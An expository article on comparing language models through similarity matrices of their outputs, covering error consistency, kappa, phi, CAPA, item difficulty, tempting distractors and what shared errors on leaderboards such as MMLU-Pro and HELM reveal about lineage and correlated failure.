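# Comparing language models by the similarity of their outputs: shared errors and shared lineage

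## What a similarity matrix of model outputs is, and why models may agree

A similarity matrix is a square table with one row and one column per language model, in which each cell scores how alike two models' outputs are. Researchers use it to study both shared mistakes and copying. People increasingly have one model check another's work, or have several vote on an answer, which helps only if the models do not all make the same mistakes. Developers also argue over whether a rival built its model by copying theirs.

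The table compares only the models' behaviour. Goel, Strüber and colleagues call this functional similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They contrast it with representational similarity, which compares models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activity. A functional comparison needs only the models' answers, so it works even when their owners keep the weights private. But we can only infer a model's internal workings or history from those answers.

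### Building the table

The analyst chooses the models and then the probes, which are prompts that go to every model. The analyst then collects one or more outputs per model and probe, scores the similarity of each pair of models, and enters the scores in the matrix. Five models make 10 pairs, and 38 models make 703.

Each row stands for a model together with its instructions and its sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, define their unit of comparison this way. The same probe may also reach different models in different forms, because chat services wrap the user's text in extra markers. For that reason, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, analysed chat-only models separately from those that simply continue a text.

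The scores in use look at quite different things:

- Right or wrong: how often two models succeed and fail on the same questions.
- Choice of wrong option: how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer.
- Wording: how often the same prompt draws the same characters, words or phrases from both.
- Meaning: how close two responses lie once another program has turned each into a list of numbers that reflects its sense.
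- Compressed length: how much space a file-compression program saves by packing two responses together instead of separately.

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of comparing models by whether their answers are right or wrong. They gave five chatbots 500 everyday calculation problems and marked each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They put the marks in a correctness matrix, a table of models by questions, and used it to compute a correlation for each pair of models. The correlations ranged from 0.38, for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 0.65, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They interpreted these results to mean that the models share some weaknesses, but that differences in architecture and training keep the overlap from being complete.

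### Failing together and sharing an origin

People assembling a panel of models want to know whether its members will fail on the same inputs. Those investigating copying want to know whether two models share an origin, and are mainly interested in lineage. A model's lineage is its descent from earlier models, through copied or further-trained weights or through training on their outputs.

Someone assembling a panel of models to check one another doesn't need to know why two models agree. If both miss the same questions because the questions are hard, the second is as poor a check on the first as a copy would be. Someone investigating whether the models share an origin does need to know the cause, because hard questions can lead unrelated models to make the same errors. A high similarity score can therefore show that two models fail together, at least on questions like those in the test,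 without showing that they have a common origin. Models with a common origin also don't necessarily fail together. For example, a developer can copy a model and train the copy further on arithmetic until it solves most of the problems the original gets wrong.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared image-recognition programs with people in *Beyond accuracy*. They argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. For example, two sorting programs can return the same ordered list by different procedures. Similar strategies do not establish common ancestry either, because developers working independently may arrive at the same strategy.

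The evidence that models from the same family make similar errors is mixed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on two large leaderboards, models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, but so did highly accurate models from different developers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities whose exact values nobody could look up, and found no clear difference in error correlation between same-family pairs and other pairs. Fifteen models provide few same-family pairs, so they could have missed a modest family effect.

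### A worked example

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and each model gets 800 right. A joint error is a question that both models answer wrongly, whether or not they choose the same wrong answer. If their errors were unrelated, B would miss a fifth of the 200 questions that A misses, which would make 40 joint errors. In this example they have 120, so each model misses 80 questions that the other gets right, and both get the remaining 720 right.

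| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, which here is (720 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.84. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would score 0.68, because they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2. Above 50% accuracy, expected agreement rises with accuracy. It is 0.50 for two unrelated models that are each right half the time and 0.82 for two that are each right 90% of the time. In a matrix of raw agreement, accurate models therefore look similar even when their errors are unrelated.

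Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that could be above it:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to compare human raters. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to right and wrong answers. A kappa of zero means two models agree no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of one means they always succeed and fail together.

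The phi coefficient reaches the same place by another road. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two lists of zeros and ones that mark each model's errors. The numerator is the share of joint errors minus the share expected by chance, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' standard deviations:

phi = (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5

Herambourg and colleagues filled their matrix with this coefficient. Phi and kappa are equal here because A and B are equally accurate. When two models differ in accuracy, phi and kappa differ too, and neither can reach one. If one model is 90% accurate, the other is 70% accurate, and the weaker misses every question that the stronger misses, phi is only 0.51 and kappa 0.41. A low value in the matrix may therefore reflect only a gap in ability. Geirhos and colleagues reject Pearson correlation, arguing that it does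 not measure agreement, but the choice between phi and kappa makes little difference for models of similar accuracy.

Both statistics ignore which wrong answer a model gives. A and B would score 0.5 even if they picked different wrong options on all 120 joint errors. Goel and colleagues object to computing kappa from right-or-wrong marks for this reason, and their own score, CAPA, treats different mistakes as disagreement. Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, both-wrong agreement, which is the share of the questions both models get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer. If A and B give the same wrong answer on 72 of their 120 joint errors, their both-wrong agreement is 60%, compared with 33% for models that pick at random among three wrong options.

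Joint failure and both-wrong agreement can vary separately, and Tieman and Markou show how they combine. At least one model errs on 280 of the 1,000 questions, and on 72 of those, about 26%, the two give the same wrong answer. That 26% is the product of the joint-failure share (120 / 280, or 43%) and the both-wrong agreement (72 / 120, or 60%). The 26% figure matters for a panel because a different wrong answer from B would at least alert someone to a problem.

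### Item difficulty

Every chance figure so far depends on a null model, which is an assumption about how similar the outputs of two unrelated models would be. The expectation of 40 joint errors assumes that a given model is equally likely to get any question wrong. In real tests, some questions are harder than others for models in general. This variation in item difficulty makes unrelated models fail on the same questions.

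Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy, so that each model misses 2% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 38%. Both models are still 80% accurate. If they err independently within each half, they will share 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2 errors on the easy questions and 500 × 0.38 × 0.38 = 72.2 on the hard ones, or about 72 in all, and phi will be (0.0724 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.20. The surplus in the shared error rate, 0.0724 − 0.04, comes entirely from the spread in difficulty. When both models have the same error rate on each question, this surplus equals the variance of that rate across questions, which here is 0.18 squared.

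A wider spread in question difficulty can reproduce all the agreement in the worked example. If A and B both always answer two thirds of the questions correctly, and each independently misses 60% of the remaining third, each is 80% accurate and they share 120 errors, with phi at 0.5. Nobody could tell from the four cells of the table whether this had happened or B was a retrained copy of A. Against the milder half-and-half baseline, the same 120 joint errors give a kappa of 0.37 instead of 0.5.

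The calculation problems of Herambourg and colleagues show how differences in difficulty can make errors correlate. The five chatbots solved between 27% and 44% of the physics problems but between 60% and 83% of those in mathematics and unit conversion. Given their accuracies in the seven subject areas, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 would have a phi of about 0.10 even if their errors were independent within each subject. Problems also vary in difficulty within a subject, so the true contribution of difficulty is probably larger. Coefficients between 0.38 and 0.65 are good evidence that the chatbots fail on the same problems, but without a correction for difficulty they are poor evidence about how the chatbots were trained.

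Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, measured how much question difficulty affects agreement between models on two real leaderboards, one with 72 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 451 models and about 12,000. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts each answer from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. They then correlated the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted answers, across models. When they assumed every item was equally difficult, the residuals correlated strongly. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the correction could also remove correlation caused by popular wrong options.

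Models may not be independent even if their correlations disappear after correcting for question difficulty. The only evidence that a question is hard is that many models in the sample miss it, so if they miss it because of a common flaw, the correction counts that flaw as difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this by fitting their statistical model to OpenAI's models alone. The correlations among those models fell to noise, then returned as models from other developers were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of joint answers, so the analyst must decide beforehand what the null model may explain. An analyst forecasting how often a panel of models will fail on similar questions should leave the effect of difficulty in, but one looking for common origins has to remove it, which requires a varied set of models.

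### The causes of agreement

Three causes of agreement come from how developers make models. A developer may copy the weights of an existing model and train them further, and the new model then keeps many of the original's behaviors. Developers working separately may also use overlapping training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, note that GPT, Llama and PaLM were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. When they trained pairs of small models on datasets with a controlled overlap, more overlap generally led to more similar internal representations. This is experimental evidence that shared data makes models more similar, but the experiment measured their internal representations, not their outputs. The third cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student)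 on the outputs of another (the teacher). This can pass on the teacher's phrasing and mistakes along with its skill.

Models can share lineage through copied weights or distillation. Overlapping training data can also make models' outputs similar, but this isn't lineage because neither model descends from the other. Yax and colleagues found that three separately built models, OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW, were close together in their analysis. Each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl.

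The test itself can also make models agree. Hard items produce joint errors, as above. Some distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, attract most models and so produce matching errors. If one distractor draws 75% of the wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally, two unrelated models will choose the same wrong option in 59% of their joint errors, close to the 60% in the worked example. Faulty answer keys also produce matching errors, because every model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the key of their estimation test and flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the average error per item by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main source of the correlation they had found. They suggest similar training text and properties of the items as possible sources, but do not claim to know the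 main one.

The way a question is asked can also make models agree. Some models favour certain answer letters, such as option A, when they have no other basis for choosing. Two models that share this bias will give the same wrong answer when both fall back on A and A is wrong. *AI Cartography* (2026), a statistical study of benchmarks, proves that such biases, like trouble with formatting or parsing instructions, leave a correlation among the affected questions that a statistical model based on ability alone does not capture. The proof shows that these problems are enough to produce the correlation, but not how common they are.

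Shared prompts and sampling settings can have the same effect, for instance when a badly worded instruction causes errors in every model that receives it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors by copies of one model working in the same team still correlated at up to 0.65 after they controlled for the difficulty of each item, because different runs had used different versions of the prompt. Once they also controlled for the run, no model's correlation exceeded 0.03.

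### From table to tree

A table of 703 pairs is hard to take in, so researchers often redraw it as a dendrogram, a tree diagram that a clustering rule produces from a similarity matrix. One common rule converts similarities into distances and joins the two closest models into a group. It then sets the group's distance from every other model to the average of its members' distances, and keeps joining the closest pair of models or groups until all the models are in one group. The height of each join in the tree shows the distance at which it occurred.

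The tree shows groups within groups, but it discards information to do so. If A is 0.2 from B and 0.3 from C, and B and C are 0.5 apart, the rule joins A to B at 0.2 and adds C at 0.4, so the tree places A and B equally far from C. The original distances also fit perfectly with A sitting between B and C as the parent of both, but the tree doesn't show that arrangement.

Averaging of this kind assumes that all branches have changed at the same rate since they split. Neighbour joining, which Yax and colleagues use to build trees from short completions, does not make that assumption, but it still places every model at the tip of a branch. This is acceptable in biology because the common ancestors of living species are usually extinct. A sample of language models, however, often includes the ancestor. Mistral 7B, for example, is placed at a tip beside OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, which both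 descend from it. Yax and colleagues call dendrograms of language models "just a visualisation tool" and refer readers to the matrix for detail. Both methods also produce a tree from any table of distances, even a table of random numbers.

Any flaw in a similarity score carries over to a tree built from it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models 1,145 requests that cannot succeed as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. For each pair of models, they divided the number of requests that both failed by the number that at least one failed, then drew a dendrogram from the results. The failures of the weaker openly available models overlapped most, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer, was the least similar to every other model. Wu and colleagues attributed the pattern to both ability and training provenance.

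However, their ratio is not corrected for chance, and it rises with the failure rate. If we count every request on which a model did not avoid the trap as a failure, the two weakest models failed on 91% and 88% of the requests and the two strongest on 45% and 55%. If all four erred independently, the ratio would still be 0.81 for the weakest pair and 0.33 for the strongest pair. The model that fails least would be the least similar to all the others, and a difference in training would not be needed to explain this.

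## Shared wrong answers on multiple-choice leaderboards

Some leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question, so a researcher can compute a similarity matrix without running any models. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, did this for 37 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions, most with ten options. Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced the test in *MMLU-Pro* (2024) as a harder successor to MMLU, which has four options per question.

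Bradley first asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, leaving out the passage that contained the answer and shuffling the three options every time. On three of the nine, GPT-4o picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Its choices stayed lopsided even when Bradley removed the question and left only the options. If other models tend to pick the same options, their errors will match far more often than they would if the models guessed at random.

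### A z-score for each pair

For each pair of models on MMLU-Pro, Bradley kept only the questions that both had missed and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. The null model was that each picks at random among the wrong options, which gives a one-in-nine chance of a match when there are ten options. The z-score is the surplus over that expectation, measured in standard deviations:

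z = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation of the expected matches

The lowest z-score among the pairs was 2.97, and the median was 13.15. Bradley concluded that all 37 models make similar errors and that most of the models are strikingly similar.

A z-score of 13 rules out random guessing, but it is a poor measure of how alike two models are, because it grows with the number of questions as well as with the rate of matching. Bradley's pairs shared a median of 4,592.5 errors. With that many ten-option questions, the standard deviation of the matching rate is √((1/9 × 8/9) / 4,592), or 0.0046. A z-score of 13.15 therefore means that two models match on roughly 17% of their joint errors, about 6 percentage points more than the 11% expected by chance. This conversion is approximate, because the median z-score and the median count need not belong to the same pair and some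 questions have fewer than ten options.

Because z depends on sample size, it also distorts comparisons within the matrix. Two models that give the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions they both miss get a z of about 9 if they both miss 994 questions, the fewest in Bradley's data, and about 19 if they both miss 4,592. Pairs of accurate models have fewer joint errors, so they look less alike than pairs of weak models with the same matching rate.

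Bradley then clustered the scores by two rules. Ward's method joins, at each step, the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. It broadly separated proprietary models from open ones, with one cluster for Anthropic's models and others for Meta's smaller and larger Llama models. UPGMA, the averaging rule described in the previous section, produced less distinct clusters but showed much more variety among the proprietary models than among the open ones. Bradley preferred Ward's tree because its clusters seemed more informative, but advised readers to treat both trees as qualitative guides.

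Bradley suggested that proprietary developers might use more varied training data. The z-score alone could also make their models look more varied, because the best proprietary models led MMLU-Pro at the time, and models that make fewer errors get lower z-scores.

Llama 3 70B Instruct was unlike all the other models, although Llama 3 70B, the base model Meta trained further to make it, did not stand out in this way. Bradley recommended the Instruct model as the most independent second opinion, but its apparent independence may come from how the answers were extracted. Wang and colleagues searched each model's output for set phrases such as "answer is", and when two searches failed, their program chose an option at random. A model that often worded its answers differently would therefore get random wrong answers and seem independent of the other models. Bradley did not consider this possibility.

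All 37 models missed 160 of the questions. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. In six of those seven cases the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. So when the models agreed most, they had usually chosen a defensible answer, although Bradley thought such faulty questions were exceptions in the test as a whole.

### Three larger datasets

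Kim and colleagues reported both-wrong agreement directly, which avoids the problem with sample size. They used models' answers from two leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covered 349 models on the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covered 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions with four options each. They also made a dataset in which 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, for a total of 1,800 pairs.

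On MMLU-Pro, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. The chance rate is slightly above one in nine because some questions have fewer than ten options. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than expected by chance.

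The résumé ratings have no wrong options to compare, so the researchers rated 450 of the combinations themselves, subtracted their own ratings from each model's, and correlated the differences across models.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which pairs agree most. It estimates how much each characteristic adds to a pair's agreement when the others stay fixed. The starting value in the table below is the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy that share neither a company nor, where known, an architecture. The accuracy terms show how predicted agreement changes for each standard deviation of accuracy above the average. The product term raises predicted agreement when both models are above average or both are below it, and lowers it when one is above and the other below. For the résumés, accuracy means correlation with the human ratings.

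| | MMLU-Pro (Hugging Face) | MMLU (HELM) | Résumé ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Pairs | 60,726 | 2,485 | 190 |
| Starting value | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Accuracy of one model | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Accuracy of the other | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Product of the two | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
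| R-squared | 0.340 | 0.613 | 0.415 |

R-squared is the share of the variation between pairs that the characteristics explain. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than whether two models come from the same company. Two models from different companies should match on 74% of their joint errors if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy. They should match on 52% if each is one standard deviation below average. Sharing a company adds only 2 percentage points. The company effect is about the same size in the résumé data, but with so few pairs it can't be distinguished from zero.

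The results differ on MMLU-Pro. Two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy should match on 45% of their joint errors, two average models on 40%, and two models one standard deviation below average on 39%. A pair with one model above average and one below, each by one standard deviation, should match on 38%. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds 14 percentage points, more than any of these differences in accuracy. Kim and colleagues also tried a measure that counts matching wrong answers among all questions that at least one of the two models missed. On that measure, the separate accuracy terms for MMLU-Pro fell to almost zero and only the product term remained.

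These estimates are less certain than their tiny standard errors indicate, because each MMLU-Pro model appears in 348 pairs and the regression treats the pairs as independent. The architecture variable is also a poor guide to lineage, because it records the software class that loads the model. The Yi, Falcon3 and DeepSeek models on the list share a class with Llama, although their developers trained them separately. A model that the OpenBuddy project built from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is also listed under the Llama class, so the regression treats its architecture as different from Qwen 2.5's.

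### Seventeen percent or forty-two

On MMLU-Pro, Bradley's results for the median pair imply a matching rate of about 17%, while Kim and colleagues measured 42%. Sample size cannot explain the gap. If a pair shared 4,592 errors and matched on 42% of them, its z-score would be about 60.

The two leaderboards collected answers differently. Bradley's data came from Wang and colleagues' laboratory, which usually showed models five worked examples and had them write out their reasoning before answering. The Hugging Face data contain each model's ranking of the options, and Kim and colleagues took the top-ranked option as its answer. Written reasoning changes many answers, and it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 19 percentage points. It also creates many chances for two models to make different mistakes, for example in different steps of a calculation. A ranking is closer to a model's preference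 before reasoning, and the GPT-4o experiment suggests that such preferences can be strong even without a question. If models share those preferences, their top-ranked options will match more often than their reasoned answers.

The random answers that Wang and colleagues' program supplied would also lower Bradley's rate, but probably not to 17%. If models matched on 42% of their joint errors when both gave a real answer, and at the chance rate otherwise, more than half of every model's wrong answers would have to be random to bring the overall rate that low.

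The choice of models may also matter. Bradley used whichever 37 models the laboratory had tested, including proprietary ones. Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on a leaderboard of open models and found usable data for 451. They kept every model from major developers, but no more than five from any individual who had adapted someone else's model. The pool still contains dozens of variants of Qwen 2.5. Close relatives raise the average, but the regression puts agreement at 40% even for pairs with different companies and architectures. Close relatives would therefore explain most of the gap only if many models with different architecture labels share a lineage. The published figures don't settle this, but someone could do so by scoring one set of models both ways.

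### Two pairs that match almost completely

In the HELM matrix, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Meta built the image-capable 90B model on the text-only 70B model, so the high score reflects their documented lineage. This makes the pair a useful reference point for lineage.

Google's text-unicorn, the largest version of its PaLM 2 model, and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, matched even more closely. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions, or some 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, differing on only about four. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives Unicorn's accuracy as 78.6%, and Kim and colleagues list Palmyra's as 78%. Each model's total error rate was therefore close to 22%, so the two missed nearly the same set of questions.

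Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. On its website, WRITER calls the Palmyra models its own and says they outperformed well-known models, including PaLM 2, on HELM Lite, another Stanford leaderboard.

Hard questions and tempting distractors are not a plausible explanation for this match. Every other model on HELM was tested on the same questions, and the regression predicts only 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each a standard deviation more accurate than average. The two sets of recorded answers probably have a common source. One model may have been offered under two names, one may be a lightly modified copy of the other, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice. Distillation is a less likely explanation, because a student model would have to reproduce almost all of its teacher's mistakes.

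The score cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. It is the same in both directions, so it also doesn't indicate which model came first. Nor is it evidence of wrongdoing, since companies can license models from one another. Stanford CRFM publishes the prompts and predictions behind its scores, so outsiders can look for a recording error. If the two models also matched on other tests, especially ones with free-form answers, an error in this one dataset would be an unlikely explanation.

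### Why accurate models match more often

Kim and colleagues infer from the accuracy terms that models are converging in their errors as they improve. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which also corrects for accuracy. But two weak models are both wrong on all sorts of questions, including easy ones, while two strong models are both wrong mainly on questions that most models miss. If models in general are more likely to pick the same wrong answer on those questions, strong pairs will match more often even if improvement has not made them more alike.

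Bradley's 160 universal errors suggest that the questions accurate models still miss differ from the rest. Across these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong option was spread roughly evenly between 23%, about what random choice would produce, and 100%. With that spread, two models picked at random would choose the same wrong option on at least 42% of the questions, compared with about 17% for joint errors in general. Some of the 160 have faulty answer keys, so the higher agreement can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

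Adjusting for item difficulty removed most of the excess correlation that Jo and colleagues measured on the same two leaderboards. They then allowed each model two abilities instead of one. On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, and lined up better with contributors and model families. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that tracked accuracy. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models do share some excess similarity. For HELM, they leave open whether the models err independently after adjusting for difficulty or the pool is too uniform to reveal what they have in common.

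Wrong options that are nearly correct could have the same effect. If two models both rule out the same two of three wrong options, only one remains, so they will choose the same wrong answer whenever both err, whatever their origins. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct, and that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

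*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning with distractors at several distances from the right answer, gives some evidence that near matches attract more errors than unrelated options. In Arabic, 34.4% of errors fell on near matches and 26.9% on options from an unrelated group. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, each kind of distractor drew about a third of the errors. A near match seems to attract only models that understand the question well enough to see that it is close. But the effect is weak: if each Arabic question has one distractor of each kind, two wrong models would choose the same one only slightly more than a third of the time. Yet *ADAGE* reports that models that answer wrongly tend to choose the same distractor, so particular options must attract more errors than their type alone would predict.

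*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) examined 15 exam questions that all 60 models in the study got wrong. Most of these questions asked for the best or most appropriate answer, and the paper names very similar distractors as another major cause of error. These causes are a judgement, since the study did not retest the models with different distractors.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 64–74% of the time. The paper then shuffled the questions, so that one model's answers were compared with the other's answers to different questions, and the rate fell to 26–27%. A general preference for certain answer letters would still produce matches after shuffling, so most of the matching must come from something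 about each question. That could be a tempting wrong option, an error in the answer key or a gap in knowledge that the models share.

Tieman and Markou account for tempting distractors by changing the baseline. For each pair of models, they calculate how often wrong answers drawn from the other models match on each question, then average that rate over the questions. They use this average in place of the one-in-three or one-in-nine match rate expected from random choice. If we take HELM's average of 60% as a rough stand-in for this baseline, the Llama pair's 97% is still more than nine tenths of the way from the baseline to perfect agreement, while a typical pair would show no excess agreement. The method can therefore identify unusually similar pairs, but it cannot show whether models in general have converged, because it treats agreement common to all the models as chance.

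Distractors cannot fully explain shared errors, because models also err together on questions without answer options. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation test, the errors of single answers from two different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model. The models erred in the same direction on the same items, even after the researchers adjusted for a general tendency linked to the size of the quantity. However, the test used small models, and it does not show that accurate models share more errors.

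Faulty answer keys should affect accurate models most, because these models give the true answer more often and make fewer real mistakes. Wang and colleagues' reviewers found 350 wrong answers in the key to the original MMLU test, which HELM uses. Suppose two models one standard deviation above average are both marked wrong on 1,500 HELM questions, including all 350 of these, and give the same answer to each of the 350. Without those questions, they would match on about 66% of their joint errors instead of 74%. That is still well above the 52% predicted for weak pairs, so the known faults explain only part of the difference. Undetected faults and questions with two right answers could explain more.

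Newer tests have the same problem. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of medical questions without seeing how other models had answered, and had a second reviewer defend each key that Claude questioned. Of the 94 questions that all twelve models in the study missed and at least eight answered the same way, 59 had keys for which the objection survived the review. But the auditor is also a language model, so it may share the twelve models' mistakes and reject correct keys as a result.

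In the image-question study, the models unanimously gave an answer that contradicted the key on 134 of the 1,500 questions, or 8.9%. An earlier check with fresh human labels found a similar rate of labelling errors in the same test, but nobody has shown that the two sets of questions are the same.

The résumé ratings have a similar flaw. Each model's error is its rating minus the human rating, so any quirk in the human rating enters both models' errors and makes them correlate. If the human ratings and two unrelated models' ratings all contain random noise of equal variance, the models' errors will correlate at 0.5. Halving the variance of the models' noise raises the correlation to 0.67. Better models can therefore appear to share more errors because human noise makes up a larger part of their measured errors.

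A fairer test of convergence would compare strong and weak pairs of models on the same questions, with an answer key that people had checked. Without such a test, Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that a more accurate second model will often repeat the first model's remaining mistakes on tests like these, but weaker evidence that better models have become more alike.

### Judges and employers

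Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models. They used the answers of each company's most accurate model on HELM as the answer key, then compared the scores this gave the other models with their true accuracy. Each judge overrated less accurate models, and often overrated those from its own company even more. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

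A made-up example shows why the inflation depends on shared errors. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 four-option questions, and the model it is marking is right on 600. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would agree on about 507 questions, and the judge would put the model's accuracy at 51%. Now suppose the model misses 170 of the 200 questions that the judge misses, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 60% of those 170. They would agree on 672 questions, and the judge would put the model's accuracy at 67%, 7 points above the true figure. The calculation is the same whatever causes the agreement.

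In a simulated job market, each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor fits. When each firm could hire only one person, having all the firms use the same model made the best applicants less likely to find a job, but applicants who were hired ended up at firms they liked better.

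## CAPA, a similarity score that corrects for accuracy

Both-wrong agreement, the measure Kim and colleagues used, covers only the questions that both models get wrong. Goel and colleagues wanted a single score that covers all the questions. They started from error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues' name for Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers.

Geirhos and colleagues ran three experiments with altered images. In all three, the errors of image-recognition programs matched one another more closely than people's errors did. The consistency between programs' errors and people's errors was close to zero in two of the experiments.

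Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate models, error consistency equals the share of questions on which one model would have to copy whether the other was right or wrong, if it answered the rest independently. Models A and B from the opening example, with a score of 0.5, behave as if B did this on half the questions. This doesn't mean any copying took place. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, rewrites the same formula as twice the covariance of the two sets of marks, divided by one minus the expected agreement. In that form, it measures how far the same items are difficult for both models, as they often are even when the models are unrelated.

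Goel and colleagues object that error consistency ignores both which wrong answer a model gives and how sure the models are. Suppose one model gives the two options of a question probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Error consistency counts the models as disagreeing because their top choices differ, even though their probabilities are almost identical. It also counts a model that is 99% sure of an option as agreeing completely with one that is 51% sure of it.

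### From error consistency to CAPA

CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, keeps the form of kappa but changes both of its ingredients. To get the observed agreement, the analyst multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products, and averages the sums over all questions:

observed = average over questions of the sum of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

The sum for one question is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If one model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.28 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34.

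The expected agreement requires an answer key. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Two independent models would both be right with probability m₁ × m₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂). Goel and colleagues assume that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. On a question with k options, two wrong answers then match with probability 1 / (k − 1), so:

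expected = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

When only the chosen answers are available, the analyst gives each chosen option a probability of one. A and B are both right on 720 of their 1,000 four-option questions and give the same wrong answer on 72:

observed = (720 + 72) / 1,000 = 0.792

expected = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653

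CAPA = (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.40

CAPA is lower here than the error consistency of 0.5 because it doesn't count the 48 joint errors with different answers as agreement. It would be higher, at 0.54, if A and B had given the same wrong answer on all 120 joint errors. If they had never given the same wrong answer, CAPA would still be 0.19, because they are both right on 720 questions instead of the expected 640. A positive CAPA therefore doesn't prove that two models share wrong answers. On questions with only two options, two wrong answers can't differ, so CAPA without probabilities equals error consistency.

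Using probabilities makes the score depend on confidence. If A and B keep all their choices but give a probability of 77.5% to the option they choose and 7.5% to each of the others, their CAPA falls from 0.40 to 0.12. Even two copies of the same model score less than one unless they give one option a probability of 100% on every question. Someone looking for copies therefore can't rely on a fixed threshold, and would need to know what each model scores against itself.

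### What other scores leave out

Goel and colleagues compared CAPA with the main alternatives on three requirements.

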